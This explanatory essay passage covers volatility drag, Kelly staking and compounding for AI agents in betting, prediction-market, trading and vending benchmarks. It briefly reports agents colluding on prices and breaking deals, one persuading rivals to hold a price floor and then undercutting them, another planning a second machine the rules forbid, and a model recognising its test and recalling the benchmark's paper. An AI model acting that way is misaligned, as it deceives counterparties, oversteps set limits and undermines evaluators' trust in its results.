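Volatility drag cancels half of the expected gain at the Kelly fraction and all of it at twice that fraction. At a tenth of the Kelly fraction it cancels 5%, so an agent that ignored it would lose very little.

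The same stake loses a larger share of its expected gain to drag when the edge is thinner. Suppose heads adds 42% of the stake instead of 50%, and tails still removes 40%. The swings are nearly as wide as before, but the mean return falls from 5% to 1% of the stake, and the Kelly fraction falls from 25% to about 6%. A stake of 10% of the balance lost a fifth of its expected gain to drag with the original coin, and it loses 84% with this one.

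The approximation is inaccurate when a single loss can take most of the balance. Ferguson's gambler loses the amount bet one time in three. For bets of the whole balance, the approximation gives a growth rate of about −0.11, but the true rate is minus infinity. At the Kelly fraction of one third, it gives 0.062, close to the correct 0.057.

### Stake and horizon

The drag also determines how long it takes for the expected balance to become a misleading forecast. The mean balance grows faster than the typical balance by the amount of the drag, so after T rounds

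mean balance / typical balance ≈ e^(f² s² T/2)

The mean is twice the typical balance once f² s² T/2 reaches ln 2, or 0.693. The table gives exact values for the coin.

| Share staked | Growth rate, per round | Volatility drag, per round | Drag as a share of expected growth | Rounds until the mean is twice the typical balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.049% | 0.001% | 2% | about 69,000 |
| 10% | +0.40% | 0.10% | 20% | about 690 |
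| 25% | +0.62% | 0.62% | 50% | about 112 |
| 50% | 0% | 2.5% | 100% | about 28 |
| 100% | −5.3% | 10.1% | 208% | about 7 |

Every row uses the same coin and the same form of returns, and the slope test would give 1 throughout. Yet an agent that stakes 1% for a few thousand rounds can treat its returns as additive and choose by expected value. Luck is a bigger concern for this agent than compounding. Its accumulated growth takes about 84 rounds to exceed one standard deviation of the random variation, but the mean and the typical balance diverge much later. An agent that stakes everything has to account for compounding within the first ten rounds.

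Rearranging the formula gives a rule that works for any agent with multiplicative returns and moderate swings:

rounds until the mean is twice the typical balance ≈ 1.4 / (variance of the percentage change in the balance)

For typical swings of 20% a round, the rule gives about 35 rounds. For swings of 5% it gives about 550, and for swings of 1% about 14,000. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the agent's edge, which is much harder to measure than the variance. Estimating the coin's mean return of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,000 tosses. If returns follow a bell curve, 200 rounds are enough to estimate the variance to within about 10%. A principal can therefore learn fairly early when the average will start to mislead, but may have to wait much longer to learn how the stake compares with the Kelly fraction.

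Measuring the growth rate directly doesn't avoid this problem. Under multiplicative returns, the obvious estimate is the geometric mean, which is the ratio of the final balance to the initial one, raised to the power 1/T, where T is the number of time steps. Sheng and Baumann point out that noise makes this estimate unreliable in short samples and that it doesn't work with negative values.

Even the estimated variance can be badly wrong if large losses are rare. If an agent earns 1% on its stake in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and loses the whole stake in the other, about 61% of 500-round records will contain no loss, and the variance computed from them will be zero. The size of a loss can't be estimated from a record that doesn't contain it, so the principal has to ask what the worst outcome of a round could be.

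Turbulent periods can also increase the drag that volatility puts on growth. Sheng and Baumann derive the growth rate of an agent that moves between conditions, each with its own drift and volatility. This rate is the average of drift minus half the variance (the drag), weighted by the time the agent spends in each condition. If the balance swings by 2% a round in nine rounds out of ten and by 20% in the tenth, the average drag is about eleven times the drag in the calm rounds.

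The rule for the number of rounds also assumes that the rounds are independent. *Scaling behavior in economics* reports conflicting findings on whether a company's good years tend to follow one another. If an agent's returns have a correlation of 0.3 between successive rounds, 0.09 between rounds two apart, and so on, the mean balance pulls ahead of the typical balance almost twice as fast as it would with independent rounds, though the growth rate of a single run stays the same.

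Knowing the form of the returns doesn't guarantee a visible benefit within a given number of rounds. Price and Connaughton simulated five agents with different attitudes to risk, 100,000 times for each type of gamble. The agent whose attitude matched the gamble stood out more clearly after 300 rounds than after 30, but some of the bolder agents were more likely to win very large amounts. They hesitated to define which distribution of final balances was "best" after a finite time.

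Whether returns are multiplicative enough to matter thus depends on the stake and the horizon together, with the horizon measured in rounds. Suppose two agents have the same multiplicative returns, and their balances typically move by 1% a round. The mean balance would take more than 250 years to reach twice the typical balance for an agent that makes one decision a week, but under five months for an agent that makes 100 decisions a day.

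## Agents that trade and bet

An agent that bets or trades from a single account is in nearly the same position as the gambler for whom Kelly derived his formula. A loss leaves the agent less money for the next bet, and a win leaves it more. The odds are usually the same for small and large bets, so the return per unit staked doesn't depend on the balance, at least until the agent's orders are big enough to move the market.

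The account compounds if the agent stakes a share of it on each bet, while a fixed bet of £10 gives additive returns. Returns are also additive from one day or test question to the next if the principal resets the account in between, taking any profit and covering any loss. Fixed stakes can still ruin the account, because a £10 bet that is 5% of a £200 balance is half of the balance once losses have reduced it to £20.

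### A football season

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, gave language models a bankroll and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the model receives the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, writes and runs code to predict the results, places its bets and then receives the scores. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, and on whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It can use decades of past results and detailed player statistics. A season takes 500 to 1,000 calls to software tools.

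The bankroll starts at £220, which the published results rescale to £100,000, and nobody refills it. The simulated bookmaker accepts any amount up to the whole bankroll at the posted odds, so the return per unit staked is the same at every balance. In real markets, large bets can move the odds. The horse-racing bettor Bill Benter, whom Grady and colleagues cite as a model of the method, had to limit his stakes for this reason. The model must place at least one bet each matchday, which can be as small as a penny.

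After each matchday, the model's reward is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. Over the season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the initial one, so the model maximises its expected total reward by staking the Kelly fraction. A growth argument suits this setting unusually well because growth is also the stated goal.

Five models played five seasons each, always against the same fixtures. All five lost money on average.

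| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs, out of 5 | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | +0.080 |

Six of the 25 runs ended in ruin and three made a profit. The last column compares the models' probabilities with the market's on the bets the models placed. Log loss is a score for probability forecasts, and lower is better.

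Gemini 3.1 Pro's row shows how an average over runs can mislead. Three of its runs ended with nothing, one with about £36,400 and one with £133,700. The last run accounts for 79% of the mean final bankroll, while the median run went bankrupt. The profitable run was also the one whose returns were additive instead of compounding, because its code calculated every stake as a share of a fixed £200 rather than the current bankroll.

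The reward and the headline figure also rank the models differently. The logarithm for a bankrupt run is minus infinity, so a single one makes a model's average reward minus infinity. By that average, GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 tie for last, despite Gemini's good season.

Claude Opus 4.6 never went bankrupt, so its mean and typical returns can be compared directly. Four of its five runs returned +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8% and −44.7%, and the mean implies about −19% for the fifth. The mean loss was 11.2%, while averaging the logarithms of the five final balances gives a typical loss of about 14%. The spread in returns accounts for about three percentage points of that typical loss, and the other 11 points also appear in the expected value.

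### Betting without an edge

Bookmakers in Britain often quote decimal odds, which are the total payout per £1 staked. With decimal odds o and a winning probability p, the Kelly formula becomes

f = (p × o − 1) / (o − 1)

This is positive only if p is greater than 1/o. But the values of 1/o for a match's outcomes add up to more than 1, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin, which averaged about 5.3% in this season's odds. If the market's probabilities are right apart from the margin, every £1 staked returns about 95p on average and the Kelly stake is zero for every bet. A bettor has to be more accurate than the market by enough to cover the margin before stake size matters.

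None of the models managed this on average. Grady and colleagues give a formula for a bettor who spreads the whole bankroll over the possible outcomes in proportion to their estimated probabilities, at odds with no margin:

growth rate = D(truth, market) − D(truth, model)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bankroll grows if the model is closer to the truth than the market is. The difference in log loss estimates this growth rate with the sign reversed, so the positive numbers in the last column of the table point to negative growth for all five models, even before the margin. The order of the models in that column also matches the order of their losses. Grady and colleagues conclude that poor prediction was the fundamental cause and that poor risk management often made the losses worse.

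Stake size still determines how much a bettor without an edge loses. Suppose an agent with no edge over the market places 115 bets one after another, GPT-5.4's average for a season, all at odds of 3.0 with a 5.3% margin.

| Share of the balance staked on each bet | Change in the expected balance | Change in the typical balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | −6% | −7% |
| 4% | −21% | −33% |
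| 8% | −37% | −68% |
| 20% | −69% | −99.5% |

At a stake of 1%, nearly all of the loss comes from the margin and compounding hardly matters, but at 8%, the volatility drag is larger than the loss from the margin. GPT-5.4 used stakes of roughly 4–8% in most of its runs, so for that model a season was long enough for compounding to matter.

Its best run shows how much luck can affect results at these stakes. The model staked 8% of its bankroll at a time and rose from £220 to £496, then lost ten bets in a row, which at that stake leaves 43% of the balance. The run recovered with a bet of £8.64 on Arsenal against Aston Villa at odds of 10, which returned £86.40. If the model was still staking 8%, its bankroll was about £108 before that bet. It ended the season with £295. Because later stakes were proportional to the bankroll, losing the Arsenal bet would have reduced all later balances by the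 same proportion, and the best of the 25 runs would have ended at about £158, a loss of 28%.

### Kelly stakes on wrong probabilities

The Kelly formula doesn't help if the probability is wrong. In the opening match of the season, Burnley, a newly promoted team, played Manchester City, the champions. The odds on Burnley were 8.0, which implies a chance of about 12% after removing the bookmaker's margin. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had trained a statistical model that put the chance at 40.1%. The full Kelly stake for that estimate is (0.401 × 8 − 1) / 7, or about 32% of the bankroll. Opus was betting a quarter of the Kelly stake to guard against estimation errors, so it put £17 on Burnley. It also bet £6 on a draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals, and lost all three bets.

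If the market was right about Burnley, a long series of bets like this one would shrink the typical balance by about 2% a bet at the quarter stake and about 18% at the full stake. An agent that believed its own estimate of 40.1% would expect the full stake to grow the balance by about 27% a bet. The formula sets a larger stake the more the agent overestimates its chance of winning.

After that day, the agent replaced its model with one that relied heavily on the bookmakers' odds. Its bankroll fell as low as £135 and finished at £219, almost exactly where it had started. In another run, GPT-5.4 found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the market's (a log loss of 0.974 against 0.971) and placed one-penny bets on 60% of the matchdays. The correct Kelly stake was zero, but the rules required it to bet, so this was as close as it could get.

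In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula but didn't use it when placing bets. Nine had no principled way of setting stakes. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a quarter of the Kelly stake but, in one run, kept sending badly formed commands, one of which placed £251 on Burnley against Luton. That was 98% of its remaining bankroll and more than it had started the season with. Losing a 98% stake leaves 2% of the balance, which would have to grow 50-fold to recover. Such an error does much more damage in an account that carries over than in one that the principal tops up the next morning.

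Fixed stakes also led to bankruptcy, as in one Gemini run that bet £10 at a time, about 4.5% of its initial bankroll. The stake didn't shrink after losses, as a constant share of the bankroll would have, so as the run lost money, each bet risked a larger share of what was left.

People given the same data and a week to prepare did somewhat better. A person with two years' experience of football models made 5.1% from only 39 bets, and a deep-learning researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. The profit is weak evidence, because that bettor's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets. *KellyBench* covers a single season, so its ranking of the models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 made a profit in about a third of the seasons simulated by resampling its daily results. When Grady and colleagues gave Opus the experts' scoring rubric, which rewards practices such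 as betting a fraction of the Kelly stake, its mean loss over three runs was only 0.7%.

The five models were current in the spring of 2026. Later models may find an edge that these did not, but they may also have memorized more of the season's results. The training data of all five models already extends past the end of the season, and GPT-5.4 recalled the score of the Burnley match in its reasoning before deciding to rely on its statistical model. A newer model's profit on this season would therefore need to be checked on matches outside its training data.

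### Choosing the next stake after a loss

Football betting tests two skills at once, predicting results and setting stakes. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to predict by using a slot machine. The machine pays three times the bet 30% of the time and otherwise keeps the bet, so each bet loses 10% on average. Each game starts with $100 and ends when the model stops or goes bankrupt. In one version every bet is $10, and in the other the model chooses an amount from $5 to $100 each round.

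Results add across games, and they compound within a game only if the model stakes more when it has more.

Six models played 1,600 games in each version. With fixed bets, between 0% and 3.1% of a model's games ended in bankruptcy. When the models chose their own bets, between 5% and 72% did. The rate rose most for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

The Kelly formula for this machine gives 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −0.05, so the right stake is zero, and any bet also has a negative expected value. A model that keeps playing is therefore maximising neither growth nor expected value, so these results aren't evidence that the models maximised expected value where they should have maximised growth. Some prompts didn't reveal the odds, and in those cases a few exploratory bets could be sensible. Lee and colleagues found that telling a model to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between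 the two versions, while telling it to maximise its final balance did not.

In a game like this, a player who bets $10 a round and never stops will certainly go bankrupt, after 100 rounds on average. With $50 bets, the average is 20 rounds. Most games with fixed $10 bets didn't end in bankruptcy because the models stopped long before round 100.

Bigger bets can't be the whole explanation, however. In another test with three of the models, both versions had the same maximum bet, set at $10, $30, $50 or $70. Models had to bet the maximum every round in the fixed version and could bet any amount up to it in the other. Models that chose their own bets still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum. GPT-4o-mini bet only about $15 to $20 on average when it could bet up to $70, but it kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds.

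Lee and colleagues then separated choosing a bet from choosing it again. They tested Llama 3.1 8B under four rules:

| Rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% |
| The model picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $100 each round | 80% |

Letting models choose their bet made little difference if they chose once, but a very large difference if they chose again each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from the decisions models make after losing. In the main experiment, models with a free choice raised the share of their balance that they bet by 58% on average after a single loss. With fixed $10 bets, that share also rises after a loss, by about 10%, because the balance is smaller. A bettor who maximises growth in a game with constant odds keeps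 the share the same and so bets less money after a loss.

Part of the gap in the four-rule test may arise because the fixed rule gives the model a natural point to stop. Losing a $70 bet leaves $30, which is too little for the next one. In a similar comparison, Llama also placed no bet in many of the fixed games, so the difference partly reflects whether it started to play. The second open model, Gemma 2 9B, showed the same effect on a much smaller scale, with bankruptcies rising from 1% to 15%.

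The six models were already old or small by the standards of 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The design is more useful, because a principal can easily repeat it with any agent. It tests whether the agent changes the share it stakes after a loss even though the odds have not changed. If the agent does, its losses will compound faster than its average stake would imply.

### Real money on prediction markets

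A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade such contracts on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes about markets on topics such as weather, politics, sport and share prices. It could search the web and keep notes, and nobody overrode its trades.

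These accounts carried over for the whole period, without refills or withdrawals. The models couldn't borrow or put more than 15% of the account's current value into any one market, so the largest permitted stake rose and fell with the balance. They were instructed to make the greatest possible profit and to size positions according to confidence, risk and available capital. They were not instructed to grow the logarithm of account value.

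For a contract that costs c dollars and pays out with probability p, the Kelly fraction is

f = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Zhang and colleagues worry that the limit stops a model from betting enough when it correctly gives a 90% chance to an event priced at 60 cents. The Kelly formula puts the right stake at 0.3/0.4, or 75% of the account, which is five times the 15% limit. The typical account would grow by about 25% per bet at the full Kelly stake and by about 7% at the limit. But if the model is overconfident and the chance is really 60%, as the market price implies, the typical account would shrink by about 27% per bet at the 75% stake and by less than 1% at the limit.

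On this evidence the models needed the insurance. All six lost money.

| Model | Final value | Total return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | $8,398 | −16.0% | 16.3% |
| Grok 4.20 (a pre-release version) | $7,999 | −20.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | $7,950 | −20.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $7,409 | −25.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $6,950 | −30.5% | 30.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $6,925 | −30.8% | 30.8% |

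(The two figures for GPT-5.2 can't both cover the whole period, because an account that ends 20.5% below its starting value has fallen by at least that much from its peak.)

Volatility drag can explain only a small part of these losses. For drag alone to produce a typical loss of 20% in 57 days, an account with no edge would have to swing by about 9% every day, and accounts that volatile would usually show deeper falls than these. In four of the six cases, the largest fall from a peak is almost the same as the total loss, so the account was hardly ever ahead. This is the pattern of an agent that has no edge and steadily pays to trade. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of a model's first purchase in a market was a strong predictor of its final result, but the amount of research it did was not.

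Trading costs can turn a small edge into a negative one. The gap between the buying and selling price of a contract was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought at 50 cents and sold at 48 in an unchanged market lost 4% of its stake, nearly as much as the bookmaker's margin in *KellyBench*. Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades in the 57 days. A test that leaves out these costs can produce a positive Kelly fraction when the true one is zero. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 studies in which trading agents acted in a real, simulated or historical market, and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

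The same six models also had real money on a second exchange, Polymarket, from 9 February, where they could search for markets themselves. They lost 1.1% on average in four weeks, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi in the same period. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models chose better markets or the prices were more favourable. Some models also traded very little. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, so it kept all its money, and Grok 4.20 made 18.

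### Leverage

The agents discussed so far could not stake more than they had. Leverage lets a trader hold a position worth several times the account, usually with borrowed money or through a contract that has the same effect. With a leverage of 10, a 1% rise in the price adds 10% to the account and a 1% fall removes 10%.

In the growth formula, leverage is a stake f greater than 1, so tenfold leverage multiplies the expected gain by 10 and the volatility drag by about 100.

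If an asset rises by 3.1% or falls by 2.9% each day with equal probability, its mean return is 0.1% a day. The table shows what happens to an account holding this asset over 14 days if the trader restores the same leverage every morning and borrows for free.

| Leverage | Change on a good or bad day | Expected change in 14 days | Typical change in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.1% or −2.9% | +1.4% | +0.8% |
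| 2 | +6.2% or −5.8% | +2.8% | +0.3% |
| 5 | +15.5% or −14.5% | +7% | −8% |
| 10 | +31% or −29% | +15% | −40% |
| 20 | +62% or −58% | +32% | −93% |

The Kelly fraction for this asset is about 1.1, so the best policy is to borrow almost nothing. Growth turns negative at a leverage of about 2.2. Interest on the loan would lower both figures. Leverage also makes ruin possible again, since a 5% fall in the price wipes out an account with twentyfold leverage. In practice the exchange closes the position somewhat earlier to protect itself, so the loss is permanent even if the price recovers.

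Leverage also makes the expected balance a poor guide to the typical balance sooner. For this asset, the expected balance reaches twice the typical balance after more than four years without leverage, but after about 15 days with tenfold leverage. By changing a single setting, a principal can therefore turn an agent whose returns are close enough to additive for most purposes into one whose returns compound strongly.

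### What a two-week contest can show

In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with leverage. Each model started with $10,000 in real money and traded for a little over two weeks. Two made a profit, the better one gaining about 22%, and the other four lost between roughly 30% and 63%.

As the table shows, compounding can do serious damage in two weeks when leverage is high. A contest like this can therefore reveal that an agent takes positions far too large for its account. If the typical trader with tenfold leverage loses 40% in 14 days despite a real edge, heavy losses by most contestants are unsurprising and needn't mean that their forecasts were bad.

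Two weeks is far too short to show that an agent has an edge. For the asset in the table, the expected gain over 14 days without leverage is 1.4%, and the standard deviation is about 11%. The expected gain takes 900 days to equal one standard deviation. Leverage doesn't shorten this, because it multiplies both by the same factor.

The winner's balance is especially uninformative. With tenfold leverage on this asset, about 9% of traders have at least ten good days out of 14 and end with nearly four times their money or more. If six equally skilled traders bet independently, the chance that at least one does this is 43%. The ranking then mostly reflects luck with a large stake. A contest that rewards only first place also gives every entrant a reason to stake more than the Kelly fraction.

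The longer record from *Prediction Arena* is a real example of the same problem. On 6 February, 25 days in, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5%, with $11,554. It would have looked like a profitable trader if the trial had ended that day. After 34 days it led the six models but was down 4.4%, and it finished the 57 days down 20%. Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models with simulated money for three days, and their results on Polymarket ranged from +6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to −10% for Claude Opus 4.6. They consider three days too short for any statistical conclusion.

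In a short trial, a principal learns more by recording the stakes than by comparing final balances. Two weeks of decisions are enough to show what share of the account an agent risks and whether that share jumps after a loss. Until the record is long enough to measure the agent's edge, the market price is the safer estimate of the odds, and using it implies no edge and therefore a Kelly stake of zero.

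## Agents that run a business

A trading agent can usually double its position when its money doubles. A shop can grow in proportion to its money only while a lack of money limits it. Once its shelves are full or its customers have bought all they want, the agent running it has nothing useful to spend extra cash on. A business can therefore compound in its first weeks and then settle into a roughly constant income, even though its account balance carries over throughout.

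### A shop with a ceiling

Suppose an agent opens a shop with $500. Every two weeks it buys stock, sells all of it and makes a 40% profit on what it spent. Demand limits the profit to $600 a cycle, so the shop can't use more than $1,500 of stock. This is the capped return described earlier, with r = 0.4 and K = 1,500.

| Cycle | Profit | Balance afterwards | Growth in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
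| 1 | $200 | $700 | 40% |
| 2 | $280 | $980 | 40% |
| 3 | $392 | $1,372 | 40% |
| 4 | $549 | $1,921 | 40% |
| 5 | $600 | $2,521 | 31% |
| 10 | $600 | $5,521 | 12% |
| 26 | $600 | $15,121 | 4% |

The shop compounds for four cycles and then adds $600 a cycle. Without the ceiling, it would end the year with about $3.1 million.

A loss costs the shop more in the early phase. If a thief takes $250 before the first order, the shop reaches its ceiling two cycles later and ends the year about $1,240 poorer. The same theft in the second half of the year leaves the shop $250 poorer at year's end.

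### Fixed fees and lost orders

If the shop also pays a fixed fee of $28 a cycle, or $2 a day, its balance grows to $672, $913, $1,250 and $1,722, and after that the shop adds $572 a cycle. The fee changes what counts as ruin, because a balance below $70 earns less than $28 a cycle and shrinks even when every sale goes well. A shop with $60 runs out of money in the sixth cycle despite making 40% on its stock each time.

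Suppose also that each order has a 5% chance of going to a supplier who takes the money and delivers nothing. In each of the first four cycles, the agent spends its whole balance on stock, so one lost order ends the business. The chance of that is 18.5% over the four cycles. A shop with $5,000 still orders only $1,500 of stock, so it would have to lose four orders in a row to be wiped out, which has about a six-in-a-million chance.

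The Kelly formula gives a stake of 82.5% of the balance for such an order (0.95/1 − 0.05/0.4). With a balance of $500, that leaves $87.50 in reserve. But the formula leaves out the fee, which reduces the reserve to $59.50 if the order fails, and that is too little to recover from.

Splitting each order equally between two unrelated suppliers protects the agent better and cuts the risk of ruin in the growth phase to a little over 1%. An agent that maximises its expected balance at the end of the year has nearly the same reason to do this as one that maximises growth, because an early bankruptcy costs it more than $10,000 of expected later profit.

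### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, has built a simulation with much the same structure, called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent gets $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by e-mail and moves the goods from storage to the machine. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten consecutive days. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock counts for nothing.

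An agent that did nothing could pay the fee for 250 days, but bad purchases can bankrupt it sooner. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes an example from Andon Labs in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, not enough for 18 more days of fees. In the original version of the benchmark, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), every model broke down in some runs, including the models that usually made a profit.

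Recent models do much better. The table combines the official leaderboard with later results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and two figures that the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in November in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). All the figures are averages for agents working alone.

| Model | Average final balance | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
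| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |

GPT-6 Astra's result happens to be close to that of the hypothetical shop. A final balance can't show how the agent got there, but the balance halfway through the year can. If Astra's money had grown at a constant percentage rate, it would have had about $2,800 at that point and would have made half of its final balance in the last 74 days. If it had gained the same amount every day, it would have had about $8,000. Andon Labs publishes a chart of the average balance by day, on which a reader can make this comparison for any model. (The figure of +$822 a month on the same page is a trend across successive model releases and has nothing to do with growth within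 a run.)

The rules make near-linear growth much more likely than compounding, because the agent has one machine and demand, as described, does not depend on its bank balance. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. That is four times the best models' results but only a fiftieth of what the hypothetical shop would make without a ceiling. The machine and its customers evidently limit a skilled operator, and the $500 of starting money matters only for the first few weeks.

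The leaderboard can show either the arithmetic or the geometric mean of the runs, but the two differ little for the top models. GPT-6 Astra's published spread is ±$1,074, and its two means should differ by only about 1% whether that figure is a standard deviation or a standard error. The means differ sharply when some runs end in ruin, as in *KellyBench*.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how caution in the wrong phase can reduce profit. According to Andon Labs, as reported by 新智元, the model placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track of earlier events. In the hypothetical shop, paying 40% more for stock would wipe out the profit. Small orders make sense while one lost delivery could end the business, but they add little safety for an agent with several thousand dollars and one machine to fill.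 Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to risk aversion. The model also recognised that it was in a test and recalled details of the benchmark's published paper, so its caution may have been partly a response to the test.

### The Arena and the second machine

Vending-Bench Arena needs separate treatment because it puts several agents' vending machines at the same location, so each agent's income depends on the others' prices. In four games between the three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026, the average balances were $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol (27% lower than it achieved alone), $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 (12% lower) and $7,930 for Grok 4.7 (25% lower).

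News reports sometimes attribute results from one test to the other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's average in the Arena, but the model averaged that amount when running a machine alone, as Inc. Russia correctly reports.

Competition can make income much more volatile without making it compound. In one game that Inc. Russia describes, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. An agent with ten times as much cash would have lost the same sales, though it could have survived the price war longer.

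Claude Opus 5 also started selling goods wholesale to its competitors and planned to install a second machine, although the rules allow only one. A real owner might welcome that plan, because expanding lets a business earn more than its current capacity allows. Suppose the hypothetical shop could open another site for $3,000, plus $1,500 for stock, and earn another $572 a cycle there. The new investment would return 12.7% a cycle. If the agent could keep opening such sites, its profits would compound again, in steps and at about a third of the original rate. To judge whether a business agent's returns compound, a principal therefore has to know whether the agent may spend profits on new capacity and whether there are enough customers to use it.

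### Twenty machines and plenty of cash

Giving an agent more machines doesn't make its returns compound if the number of machines is fixed. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days, in a simulation based on a real vending company's sales records. Each machine holds at most 200 units, so 40,000 yuan is enough to fill all 20 if units cost 10 yuan or less on average. Orders take about three days to arrive, and each restocking visit to a machine costs 35 yuan.

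Apart from a random factor that averages one, the expected number of purchases at a machine on a given day is

U × W / (U + W)

W is the total attraction of the goods on the shelf, which depends on the products, their prices, how full the machine is and the weather. U is the weight given to buying nothing. When W is small, sales rise almost in proportion to it. As W grows, sales approach a ceiling of U. The formula does not include the agent's cash. The random factor multiplies the machine's demand, so a good or bad day is no larger for a rich agent than for a poor one with the same shelves.

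Cash also doesn't limit what the agent can order, because its balance can go negative without incurring interest or ending the run. The agent can therefore skip the early compounding phase and can't go bankrupt, so Kelly arguments barely apply.

Five models each ran the business three times. The baseline is a rule-based program that sets stock targets from the last 30 days of demand, restocks each site weekly and adjusts prices by trial and error.

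| Operator | Final net assets, yuan | Standard deviation | Shelf space in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 34,090 | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | – | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 16,700 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 27,200 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11,330 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 41,750 | 42% |

Net assets are cash plus unexpired stock at cost. All 15 language-model runs ended above 40,000 yuan, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs beat the rule-based program.

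Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest return on its stock, with a gross profit of 5.9% a day on the money tied up in it. If the agent could have reinvested at that rate for 180 days, 40,000 yuan would have become more than a billion. It gained only 63,000 yuan, and its machines stood empty on a quarter of all site-days. A high return on stock is valuable to a business that is short of money, but this business was limited by empty shelves. GPT-6.1 Sol earned far more by keeping its shelves nearly full.

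The growth of assets over time is also inconsistent with compounding. Shi and colleagues compared days 16–45 with days 136–165. If assets had grown at a constant percentage rate from their starting value to their final value, the daily gain would have been 1.7 times as large in the later period for Kimi K3 and 3.9 times for GPT-6.1 Sol. Instead, the average daily gain fell for all five models and in 13 of the 15 individual runs. Weather, holidays and stock levels differed between the two periods, so Shi and colleagues don't treat the fall as proof that the agents failed to learn. All the runs also took place in one simulated world.

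Some of the agents put more money into the business, but there was no productive use for it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made more gross profit in the later period, but extra warehouse and visiting costs used up most of the gain. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for a month. It already had 2,158 units in the warehouse, which cost about 65 yuan a day to store. Reinvesting in stock that doesn't sell increases the business's assets on paper but lowers its income.

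### Real shops and who pays for their losses

Agents have also run shops with real goods. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs let the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money in its first month, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Futurism reports that in a later trial at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000 while another acted as its chief executive. The kiosk's purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business went broke.

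The kiosk's account was ruined, but the agent had no money of its own to lose. Whoever put up the $1,000 bore the loss, and that is a small sum for a company or a newspaper. If the sponsor refills such an account after a loss, the account's later record needs the correction for refills described earlier.

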